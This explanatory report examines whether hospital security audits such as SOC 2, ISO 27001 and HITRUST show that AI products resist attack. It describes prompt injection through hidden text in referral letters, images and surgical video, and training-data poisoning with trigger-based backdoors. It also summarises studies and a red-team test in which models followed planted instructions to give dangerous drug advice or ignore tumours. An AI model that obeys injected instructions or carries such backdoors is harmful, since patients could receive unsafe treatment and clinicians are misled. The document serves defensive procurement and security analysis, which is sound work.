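# Buying AI for hospitals: can security certifications replace proof that a system resists attack?

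## AI products hospitals buy and the assurances they ask for

Hospitals buy artificial intelligence (AI) products that help interpret scans, predict which patients will get worse, write clinical notes and answer patients' questions. Most of these products handle protected health information (PHI), the identifiable patient information covered by the US privacy law HIPAA, so a hospital's security staff usually review a vendor before the hospital signs a contract. They rely heavily on attestations and certifications. An attestation, such as a SOC 2 report, is an independent auditor's report on a company's description of its controls. A control is any measure meant to reduce a security risk, such as encryption, access limits or staff training. A certification is a certifying body's formal decision that an organisation or system meets a published standard, such as ISO 27001 or HITRUST.

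These audits were designed for ordinary software. An AI model has the same weaknesses and some of its own, because an attacker can also target it through the material it reads and the data it learned from. Adversarial resilience is how well an AI system keeps working safely when someone deliberately tries to make it fail, leak data or misbehave. A hospital that accepts a SOC 2 report as proof of security is assuming that good controls also provide adversarial resilience, and that assumption needs checking.

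### The products and the companies behind them

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 national survey of 2,203 hospitals. Of those hospitals, 81% used some kind of AI, for about nine of the sixteen purposes the survey listed. The shares below come from the same analysis, which counts a hospital as a user whether ten of its clinicians have the product or all of them do.

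| Product | What it does | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Note-writing ("ambient") tools | Listen to a visit and draft the clinical note | 73% |
| Risk prediction | Estimate which inpatients are likely to deteriorate | 70% |
| Imaging AI | Help clinicians interpret scans | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | Offer advice on diagnosis or treatment | 54% |
| Patient chatbots | Answer patients directly | 32% |
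| Agents | Carry out tasks in the record system | No figure |

Hospitals adopted generative AI products, which produce new text, very quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals used them in 2024. A year later the figure was 77%, though part of that jump probably comes from a wider definition. The 2024 figure covers AI that works inside the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient record system, and the matching figure for 2025 is 61%, still close to double. The paper also found that hospitals with thorough local checks on their predictive models were more likely to be planning for generative AI than already using it, so some of the early adopters were not the most careful hospitals.

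The newest products are agents, which are software that takes actions towards a goal someone has set. *Heidi II Launches Autonomous Clinical Agents to Execute 10M Weekly Visit Tasks* (Fred Pennic, 2026) reported in October that Heidi, a company known for note-writing, had moved from documenting visits to carrying out the tasks that follow from them. Among EHR companies, Oracle Health sells an agent that lets nurses search records by voice and chart at the bedside (Jasmine Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation*), and Epic, the largest in the US, is exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). The shift matters for security because an agent's bad action may already be in the record by the time a clinician sees it, whereas a clinician can catch a bad draft before signing it.

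Several companies are usually involved in running an AI product. The hospital buys from a vendor, the vendor sends text to a model supplier, and the model runs on computers that may belong to another company, the cloud host. Among hospitals with generative AI, Richwine and colleagues found that 85% used tools from third-party developers and 61% used tools from their EHR company (many used both). Many of those third-party developers build on another company's language model. OpenAI (2026) names Abridge and Ambience, which both sell note-writing tools, among the companies that use its API, the interface that lets other firms' software send text to its models and receive answers.

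To the hospital, OpenAI is therefore a fourth party, a supplier to the hospital's vendor. A few products dominate the market, so one fourth party can affect many hospitals at once. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic belonged to health systems that had adopted a note-writing tool by June 2025 or were installing one. It also found that three products, including Abridge, made up more than 80% of the installations.

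HIPAA requires a hospital to sign a business associate agreement (BAA) with any vendor that handles its protected health information (PHI). The vendor needs a similar agreement with any model supplier that receives the same data. OpenAI, for example, offers a BAA to eligible customers. These agreements pass legal duties about patient data from the hospital to the vendor and its suppliers, but the hospital does not learn from them how those companies built or tested the model.

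Hospitals can also buy ChatGPT for Healthcare directly from OpenAI, without a vendor in between. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that ran Qwen3-235B, a model anyone can download, on its own servers and made it available inside Epic. More than a thousand staff used it over five months, and the PHI stayed on the hospital's network. But an outside company had trained the model, and the hospital had to take that training on trust.

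### Why a model is a different kind of target

Programmers write the rules an ordinary program follows, so if an attacker finds a flaw, a programmer can in principle find the faulty line and correct it. A model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the outputs look right on example data. No line of code corresponds to "treat a faint shadow as a tumour", so reading the code will not show whether the model can be fooled. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's reference vocabulary for these attacks, traces the attack routes AI adds to those of ordinary software to the statistical, data-based nature of models. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) calls AI vulnerabilities "behavioral, not syntactic".

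Language models have a further problem, prompt injection, which David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares to an old attack on databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for, say, a surname, and a careless program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a "parameterised query", which sends the command and the surname separately so that the database never treats the surname as a command, whatever it contains.

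A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives the vendor's instructions ("summarise this letter for the physician") and the letter itself as one run of text, and predicts what should come next. Developers can train a model to prioritise the vendor's instructions, mark which part is the letter, or scan the letter for suspicious phrases. David C thinks all of these lower the odds of a successful attack, but that the risk may never go away entirely because they add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

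The third difference is that a model supplier can replace or retrain the model behind a product without any change to the vendor's own code. The code will show nothing wrong, but the product may now follow an instruction that the old version ignored, or ignore one that it followed. Test results from before the update describe the old model and may not hold for the new one.

### Four attacks to keep apart

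Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have already shown attacks of these general kinds working under real-world conditions. The hospital examples here are hypothetical.

**Prompt injection** is an attack in which text, images or speech given to a language model contain instructions that the model wrongly follows. For example, a referral letter might include an instruction, in white type on a white background, to leave the patient's penicillin allergy out of the summary. The physician would not see the instruction, but the model would receive it and, if it complied, omit the allergy from the draft note. Security researchers call this *indirect* injection because the attacker does not need access to the hospital's system. In a direct injection, a patient might type a malicious instruction into a chatbot. If a tool listens to visits, someone could also speak the instruction aloud.

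**Data poisoning** means corrupting the data a model learns from or retrieves, so that it behaves wrongly. Suppose a decision-support tool looks up the hospital's guideline library before it answers. If someone with editing rights changes one dosing table, every clinician who asks about that drug is told the wrong dose. Poisoning during training is harder to spot. An attacker who adds mislabelled scans to the training set, each with the same small mark in a corner, can teach a model to misread any scan that has the mark, and accuracy tests on normal scans would not reveal the problem.

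**Evasion** means altering an input, such as a scan, so that a model misreads it. An attacker might change the pixels of a chest scan too slightly for a radiologist to notice, but enough that the imaging model stops reporting a nodule. The attacker doesn't need to hide instructions in the scan or tamper with the training data. The attack works because the model's learned boundary between "nodule" and "no nodule" differs in places from the one a human reader would draw.

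**Training-data leakage** means recovering information from a model about the records it was trained on. If a vendor trained a model only on patients of an HIV clinic, an outsider who already had some of a person's details could query the model to judge whether that person's record was in the training set. Finding that it was would reveal the diagnosis. Language models can also reproduce passages of their training text. A chatbot that discloses a record it has open at that moment is a different problem, because the record need never have been in any training set. Attackers usually obtain such records through prompt injection.

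### What a buyer can request

A hospital can ask a vendor for six broad kinds of assurance:

- A general audit, such as SOC 2, ISO 27001 or HITRUST, has an outside assessor examine the vendor's controls against set criteria.
- An AI-specific certificate is a certifying body's decision that the vendor or its system meets a standard written for AI.
- Legal clearance is a regulator's permission to sell; for AI that counts as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration requires safety and efficacy testing first, as the American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* points out.
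- An independent adversarial test has outsiders attack the system with permission and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a defined harmful result.
- Runtime protection covers the filters, permission limits and monitoring that act while the system is in use.
- A contract term is a promise the hospital can enforce, for example that the vendor will give notice before it changes the model.

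Not every kind of assurance is available for every product. Note-writing tools are the most common product in the table, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council lists them among the tools the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate. Buyers of these tools therefore generally have no FDA clearance to request.

A general audit mostly shows that the vendor follows certain processes, such as reviewing who has access, training its staff and approving changes before release. An adversarial test shows what the system did when somebody attacked it. Buyers routinely have an audit but want to know what a test would show. The question is therefore when evidence that a vendor follows a process may count as evidence that its system withstands attack.

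For some ordinary flaws, a security certification can clearly replace proof that a system resists attack. If an auditor confirms that a vendor's developers use parameterised queries for every database call, the buyer can be fairly confident that SQL injection will fail, because parameterised queries are well known to prevent it. That confidence also depends on the auditor having examined the component an attacker would target, and on that component not having changed since the audit.

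These assurances are harder to rely on for prompt injection. An auditor can confirm that a vendor filters incoming text, but someone has to attack the system and count the successes to learn whether the filter stops 30% of attacks or 99%. The language model may also belong to one of the vendor's suppliers, which the auditor never visited and which may have replaced the model since the audit.

I don't think it follows that process evidence is useless for AI, and the counterexample is a simple one.

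If an auditor confirms that the tool's EHR account cannot place orders, then injected text cannot make the tool place one, even if it completely fools the model. David C recommends limits of this sort, which ordinary code enforces outside the model. Performance evidence also has a gap, because a system that survives 500 attempts may still fail against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defences and changes method in response.

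### An example vendor

Tarnwell, an invented company, sells a tool that listens to visits, reads records sent from outside the hospital (referral letters, discharge summaries, old test results) and drafts notes and orders in the EHR. A physician has to sign each draft before it takes effect. Tarnwell rents the underlying language model from a model supplier, which runs it on a cloud host's machines.

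Tarnwell gives the hospital a SOC 2 Type II report and a HITRUST r2 certificate. In the report, an auditor describes how Tarnwell's controls operated over several months. The certificate is based on HITRUST's most demanding assessment. Both documents are genuine, and the auditors did their work properly.

The referral letter with the white text arrives from a real clinic over an encrypted connection. The tool has permission to open it and the system logs the access correctly, so encryption, access limits and logging all work as the auditor described. But the model follows the hidden line and leaves the allergy out of the draft note, then drafts an order for amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The physician, who has already seen eleven patients that morning, has a tidy note and a plausible order to sign.

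## Attacks demonstrated against medical AI

Researchers have made models follow planted instructions, as Tarnwell's tool did, in tests with medical questions, cancer images and surgical video. Nearly all of these tests were simulations on general-purpose models, so they are better evidence that such attacks are possible than of how often they happen in hospitals. Concern about attacks on medical AI is older than language models. Finlayson and colleagues wrote about adversarial attacks on medical machine learning in *Science* in 2019, when the usual concern was evasion of the models that read scans.

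### Unsafe medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations in which a patient describes a complaint, asks for a treatment and then asks whether it is safe. They ran twelve scenarios three times on each of three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. A program added hidden instructions to the patient's request in 108 conversations, and another 108 ran without them. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 others. Claude 3 Haiku resisted six times and the other two models never did. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the model still gave the unsafe advice after the patient asked about safety.

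That 94% combines very different mistakes. In five of the twelve scenarios, the unsafe advice was to take red ginseng, for instance for diabetes. Others involved oxycodone for a headache or thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy. *MPIB* (2026), a set of 9,697 medical test cases for prompt injection, criticises attack success rates for this reason. It grades the harm in each outcome from 0 to 4 and reports separately how often the grade is 3 or more.

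Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models in October 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five. Five runs of one scenario are enough to show that the attack can work, but too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

The attacker in this second experiment needs malicious code in the user's browser, such as a compromised extension, to rewrite the message before it leaves the computer. Encryption would not help, because the browser would encrypt the altered message. A hospital can restrict extensions and patch its own machines, but it can't do this on a patient's laptop. Any obstetrician would reject thalidomide for morning sickness, but the experiments included no clinician to review the advice. A patient at home might not recognize the danger, and a tired physician could accept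 a harmful suggestion that was more plausible.

Some attacks require only the ability to type. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, tested 20 models on about ten million clinical scenarios, some worded neutrally and some with social pressure, such as an appeal to authority. According to *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, the pressure raised the rate of harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%, so more than half of the harmful decisions made under pressure would probably have happened without it. Password policies and patches don't address this kind of attack, and a clinician would have to catch the errors it causes in the same way as ordinary ones.

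### Hidden text in images and video

A model that reads images can also follow instructions written into them. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanoma, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without an added instruction to ignore the tumour, for a total of 594 attacks.

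| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the added text was tiny or barely darker than its background, so a person would probably overlook it. Faint text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the two Claude models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer did not solve the problem. Telling the model to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but made no significant difference to the other three models.

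The attacker doesn't need access to the model, only a chance to alter the image before the hospital receives it, perhaps at an outside imaging centre or on a disc the patient brings in. Encrypting the transfer does not protect against changes made beforehand, though a digital signature added by the scanner would reveal them. A specialist who looked at the images would probably have seen the tumours, since Clusmann and colleagues deliberately chose conspicuous ones. The danger is greater if a hospital uses the model to decide which images a specialist looks at first. Even without an attack, the miss rates in the middle column, 17% to 41% of conspicuous tumours, are too high for that job.

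*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, tested four models on 100 surgical video clips and eight tasks, such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a piece of gauze. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% accuracy to 45% when the researchers added misleading text to the request, and to 50% when false text stayed on screen throughout the clip. Text that appeared only briefly lowered its accuracy to between 71% and 73%. GPT-o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24% when the false text stayed on screen throughout.

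Zhang and colleagues think an attacker would most likely target the connection between the endoscopy unit and the model. Ordinary security would help a lot, because an intruder on the network cannot easily alter the video if both ends encrypt it and verify each other's identity. A surgeon would also usually see a bleed that the model missed. A wrong count of gauze pads might be harder to notice, which matters because automated counting is meant to spare people from counting.

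### Whether newer models resist

In three tests from 2026, attacks succeeded less often against newer models, though none of the tests used medical tasks. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports on attacks that hide instructions in technical documents. On average, these succeeded 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (a small model that anyone can download), 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. The rates varied widely by type of attack. Attempts to suppress content, as with the missing penicillin allergy, worked on Claude Sonnet 5 only 5% of the time, whereas attempts to falsify content worked on GPT-4o every time.

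*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models acting as agents and found an average attack success rate of 19.6%. The rate was 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini, which yielded to attack in every one of Lee and colleagues' conversations. It was only 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the share of legitimate work that model completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. An attacker who cannot take over a hospital's agent may still be able to stop it from doing its job.

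*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the third test, a public competition in which entrants attacked agents with prompt injections. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts. This rate is not comparable with the five failures out of five in the thalidomide scenario, because Lee and colleagues refined an attack before repeating it, while the competition counted every attempt, including clumsy ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but those roughly 60 successes still covered 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours that entrants tried to cause.

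So the 94% figure should not be applied to the strongest models, but every model for which these papers give a rate was vulnerable to some injections. The older figures still matter for products that run on small, cheap models. A hospital that does not know which model its vendor uses cannot tell whether 94% or 0.5% is the better starting guess.

### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison language models of every size tested. The researchers trained 72 models of different sizes from scratch, mixing in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents did not work. For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.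 Very large models had seemed hard to attack because a poisoner was expected to need control of a fixed percentage of the training data.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the extra training a vendor might use to adapt a model to clinical work. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally.

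This result calls for caution. Gibberish is a much cruder effect than a wrong dose, and any clinician would notice it. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one of the backdoors (hidden responses to a trigger). Souly and colleagues also say they did not show a backdoor surviving the safety training that suppliers normally do before release.

Alber and colleagues ran a medical version of the experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data, and harmful answers rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A filter that checked the model's statements against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, but just under a fifth of its alarms were false. A clinician might well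 catch a single wrong statement but would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

Suppliers collect much of their training text from the public web, so an attacker may only need to publish web pages to poison it. Encryption, passwords and patching at the hospital or the vendor don't prevent this, and only the supplier can screen the text.

Ordinary security helps more when the attacker alters the model itself. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's internal settings was enough to implant false medical facts without affecting its other medical work. The attacker needs access to the model file, so a hospital that runs a downloaded model, like the European one Yuksel describes, can limit who may change the file and check that it matches the developer's published version.

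*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) focuses on insiders. Technicians, records staff and data analysts add to medical datasets as part of their jobs, so they can poison the data without breaking in. Strong passwords do not stop them because they are allowed to log in, though a record of who added which data would help an investigator. The paper combines 41 earlier studies with eight invented scenarios and estimates that a hospital would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice the poisoning.

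That estimate is expert judgement. Abtahi and colleagues ran no experiments, and they state that the scenarios are not documented incidents. They also overstate their evidence when they claim in the abstract that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI. Most of the results in their evidence table come from laboratory benchmarks, including collections of everyday photographs.

### A test of a working product

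In January 2026 Mindgard, a firm that sells AI security testing, attacked Doctronic's public chatbot with no more access than any member of the public has. Doctronic had just begun a pilot in Utah in which its AI renews certain prescriptions without a doctor's direct sign-off. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported that Mindgard got the chatbot to triple the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, reclassify methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and repeat false claims about vaccines. Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on January 23 and received an automated message two days later saying the issue was resolved. It wrote again to say the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed the ticket again.

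Doctronic replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. In *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (MedCity News, 2026), Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said that the pilot takes a patient's medications from the medical record, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. It covers 190 drugs and excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Pavelle argued that a user might persuade the chatbot to say it would raise a dose, but that the text could not change a prescription. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, answered that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

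If Pavelle's description is accurate, it is a good answer, because David C recommends limits of this kind. But the description comes from the vendor, and Mindgard's test neither confirms nor refutes it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says that several medical professionals rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch. Medical professionals are well placed to judge whether a renewal is appropriate, but trying to break the system takes a different skill.

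Physicians reviewed every renewal in the first phase of the pilot and would probably have caught a strange dose. *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that by the third phase they review only 5% to 10% of renewals. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. Those ratings come from comparing the AI with its supervising clinicians, so they reflect ordinary errors and don't show how well the system would resist an attack.

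### Recorded harm and ordinary break-ins

None of these experiments harmed a patient, and real attacks are hard to count. The AI Incident Database includes *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026), a news report about Lee and colleagues' simulation, so a simple count of its entries would include a laboratory study as an incident. It is just as easy to miss a real attack. If hidden text in a real letter caused Tarnwell's tool to drop an allergy, the hospital would probably treat the omission as an ordinary model error and never look for the text. A low count of confirmed attacks is therefore only weak evidence that attacks are rare, but it is not evidence that they are common.

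Ordinary break-ins are much better documented. Zhang and colleagues note that ransomware and similar attacks on healthcare grew between 2010 and 2024 and now compromise millions of patient records a year. That figure does not separate out AI vendors, but a company that sells a note-writing tool holds the same kind of records. A thief who has an administrator's password, or who finds the company's database open to the internet, can copy them without interacting with the model.

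There is a strong case for scepticism about these demonstrations. Several assume that the attacker has already compromised a browser, a network connection or a model file. Someone with malicious code in a clinician's browser can read the patient's chart directly, and has little reason to make a chatbot recommend thalidomide. Stolen records can be sold or held to ransom, but it is hard to see how an attacker would make money from a missed tumour. An exposed database also affects everyone in it, whereas a doctored letter affects one patient. Academic attention is a poor guide to risk as well. *SoK* (Chang, 2024), a survey of the field, describes research on healthcare AI security as highly unbalanced in the settings and attackers it considers.

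The sceptic is probably right that stolen passwords and exposed databases are the larger risk for most hospitals today, and a vendor that neglects them is a bad choice however well its model resists injection. The argument is weaker for attacks that need no break-in, such as a letter from outside or a message typed into a public chatbot, because the attacker uses a route the product is meant to leave open. It will also weaken as vendors give agents more to do. An agent that can search records and send messages could be tricked by prompt injection into sending those records to an outsider, giving the attacker the same data as a stolen password would.

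## What SOC 2, ISO 27001 and HITRUST audits examine

SOC 2, ISO 27001 and HITRUST audits mainly examine the weaknesses that allow ordinary break-ins. In all three, the vendor pays for the audit and decides which product, offices and computers it covers. The audits differ in who picks the controls, which affects how reliably a hospital can compare vendors' results.

### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules, and only a licensed accounting firm may issue the report. According to the Control Institute's *Attestation Standards*, the opinion covers only the controls in scope and a stated period.

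The vendor first chooses which of five categories its SOC 2 report will cover. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria* lists them as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory, so a company that handles patient records can have a SOC 2 report that leaves out privacy. The report can also leave out processing integrity, which covers whether a system's output is complete and accurate. Complete and accurate output is much of what a physician wants from a note-writing tool.

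The AICPA publishes trust services criteria for each category. These are goals, such as limiting access to the people who need it, and the vendor writes its own controls to meet them. Tarnwell, the invented note-writing company, might promise to close a departing employee's account within 24 hours, while a competitor allows a week. The AICPA also publishes "points of focus", which suggest what a good control covers, but Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a vendor's controls need not address every one. The auditor judges whether the controls, taken together, satisfy the criteria.

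The vendor's managers write a description of the system and sign a statement that it is accurate. For a Type I report, the auditor checks the description and judges whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. A Type II report also requires the auditor to test whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. To test the promise about departing employees, an auditor might get a list of everyone who left during the period, pick 25 names and look up when each account closed.

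If two of those 25 accounts stayed open too long, the auditor records an exception next to that test. The overall opinion can still be "unqualified" (clean) if the lapse was minor or other controls made up for it. If the vendor failed to meet one of the criteria, the auditor normally gives a "qualified" opinion and explains why. The auditor cannot test a control that nothing triggered, such as incident response at a vendor that had no security incidents, and should note this.

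Vendors can also leave their suppliers out of the audit, which accountants call the carve-out method. Tarnwell's report would then name the cloud host and list what Tarnwell assumes the host does, such as guarding its buildings, but Tarnwell's auditor would not test any of it. The report would also list what Tarnwell assumes its customers do.

A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, but buyers usually ask for a new one every year because each report covers a past period. Vendors often cover the months in between with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement that nothing important has changed.

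The AICPA has proposed new SOC 2 criteria and will take comments on them until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new version to cover AI. The AICPA has also proposed changes to what managers must include in their description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).

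A vendor can already write a control about AI, such as a promise to test its tool for prompt injection every quarter. The auditor would check that the tests took place. A vendor that promised only to run the tests could meet that promise even if every injection succeeded.

### ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security risk. To meet it, managers have to set a security policy, assess the company's risks, choose controls, assign responsibility for them, check the results and correct what goes wrong. The standard calls this set of routines an information security management system, and the certificate applies to that management system as a whole.

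Under ISO 27001, the company sets the scope, which may be the whole business or a single office. It lists its risks and decides what to do about each one. It then compares its chosen controls with the 93 listed in the standard's 2022 edition and writes a "statement of applicability" that records which of them it uses, which it leaves out and why. None of the 93 is specifically about AI models, although a company could list prompt injection among its risks and add its own controls.

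An outside certifying body first reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what it has written down. The company must correct any serious failure before it can receive the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifying body returns each year for a smaller audit.

A hospital usually receives only the certificate, which is a page or two with a sentence on scope and no test results. Two vendors with quite different controls can hold the same certificate, so the hospital should also ask for the statement of applicability. That document lists the controls but doesn't include an auditor's finding on how well each one works.

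### HITRUST

HITRUST is a private US company that began in healthcare. It publishes its own security requirements, approves the outside firms that assess companies against them, and issues the certificates. The vendor chooses which system is assessed and at which of three levels, and HITRUST sets the requirements. The counts in this table come from version 11 of its framework, released in 2023.

| Level | Requirements | What the assessor scores | How long the certificate lasts |
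|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 44 basic ones | Whether the vendor has put each into practice | One year |
| i1 | 182 | Whether the vendor has put each into practice | One year |
| r2 | Usually several hundred, depending on the vendor's size, systems and risks | Policy, procedure and practice, with two optional extras | Two years, with a check after the first |

The r2 uses maturity scoring. For each requirement, a vendor can earn 15 points for a written policy, 20 for a procedure that explains how to carry it out, and 40 for putting it into practice. The vendor can also earn 10 points for measuring whether the control works and 15 for acting on the measurements, but both are optional. The requirements fall into 19 groups, and the vendor must average at least 62 points in every group.

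Suppose Tarnwell has a complete policy and procedure for installing security patches, but earns only three-quarters of the points for practice because it hasn't patched some of its machines. It scores 15 + 20 + 30 = 65 and passes on that requirement. Scores are also averaged, so strong results can make up for a weak one in the same group, although HITRUST may require a plan to correct the weakness. An r2 certificate is therefore good evidence of a serious security programme, but it doesn't prove that every control works everywhere.

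The assessor cannot issue a HITRUST certificate. HITRUST's own staff review the quality of every assessment before deciding whether to certify. HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with most older audits, in which nobody independent of the issuing firm checks the work before publication. HITRUST is not neutral, since it competes with those audits and earns money from the companies it certifies, but a second review is still an advantage.

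HITRUST also lets a vendor "inherit" results, so Tarnwell can reuse its cloud host's validated controls without having an assessor examine them again. Vendors did this in 69.7% of assessments in 2025. HITRUST says all r2 certificates address risks from a company's suppliers. For an AI vendor, that may cover how the company vets its model supplier and how the cloud host protects its machines. An r2 certificate does not show whether the model follows instructions in hidden text. HITRUST sells a separate certificate for AI security.

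### Reading Tarnwell's two documents

Tarnwell's SOC 2 report opens with the auditor's clean opinion. The most important details come later, and a busy reviewer who reads only the opinion could miss them.

The reviewer should first compare the report's scope with the product the hospital is buying. The report covers Tarnwell's note-writing tool under security and confidentiality, so the auditor did not assess processing integrity or privacy. The system description also does not mention drafting orders, because Tarnwell added that feature in September 2026.

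The report covers January 1 to June 30, 2026, and the hospital is reading it in December. The model supplier replaced the model in August. In its bridge letter, Tarnwell states that its controls have not materially changed. This is true because replacing the model did not change any control Tarnwell had listed.

The exceptions are in the long section that lists each control with its test and result. At Tarnwell, two of 25 departing employees kept their accounts for nine days. Managers blame a holiday backlog and say they have automated account removal. Auditors do not normally test such replies, so the reviewer can ask for evidence and check whether the same exception appeared the year before. A few exceptions with believable explanations shouldn't cause alarm, and they suggest that the auditor checked the controls.

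The report carves out the cloud host and the model supplier. The hospital can ask for their SOC 2 reports and check that these cover the controls Tarnwell assumes the two suppliers have in place. It should also read the list of what Tarnwell assumes its customers do. The list includes setting up Tarnwell's EHR account so that it cannot place orders. Tarnwell's auditor has not checked that limit, because setting it is the hospital's job.

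The r2 certificate names the same tool and runs until February 2028. The full assessment report behind it contains the scores and any corrective plans, so the hospital should request that too. Together the documents answer some of the hospital's questions quite well:

| What the hospital wants to know | SOC 2 Type II report | HITRUST r2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Do departing employees lose access? | Yes, though 2 of 25 lost it late | Access controls met the pass mark |
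| Does Tarnwell encrypt patient records? | Yes, the auditor checked the settings | Yes, the assessor scored this |
| Does someone approve changes to Tarnwell's code? | Yes, in all 40 changes sampled | Yes, the assessor scored this |
| Does Tarnwell vet its suppliers? | Yes, it reviews them once a year | Yes, the assessor scored this |
| What data trained the model? | No answer | No answer |
| How often does hidden text change a note? | No answer | No answer |
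| Does anyone repeat security tests when the model changes? | No answer | No answer |

Tarnwell has not hidden anything. Nobody asked its auditors the last three questions.

### The case for requiring them anyway

If Tarnwell has 60 hospital customers, one audit can take the place of 60 separate inspections. Most of those inspections would never happen anyway, because few hospitals have the staff to visit every vendor. The usual alternative is a questionnaire that the vendor fills out about itself.

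*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) is an anonymous account by a customer of a compliance company. The customer used software that answered about 70% of a buyer's questions from the customer's written policies. The answers included a 200-hour penetration test (an attempt by hired experts to break in) that had never happened. The customer knew this and said nothing. A competent auditor would have asked to see the test results.

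Audits also make vendors easier to compare, some more than others. Two companies with a HITRUST i1 certificate have faced the same requirements. With SOC 2, each company writes its own controls, so a hospital has to read them as well as the auditor's opinion. HITRUST criticises that flexibility for leaving blind spots. The criticism is fair, but flexibility also lets a small start-up write controls that suit it instead of copying a bank's.

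The best argument for general audits is that they cover common problems. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* describes guidance on keeping an inventory of hardware, installing patches promptly, cutting off remote workers' access as soon as they leave and making sure that nobody approves their own changes. Missing just one of these routine tasks may be enough to let an attacker in. Verizon's 2025 breach study, which HITRUST quotes, also found that suppliers and other third parties were involved in 30% of breaches, up from about 15% a year earlier.

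The same controls can limit what a successful prompt injection does. If Tarnwell's tool can open only the record of the patient in the room, hidden text in a letter cannot make it send out other patients' records. Logs would help investigators find the letter afterwards.

### When staff don't follow the certified practices

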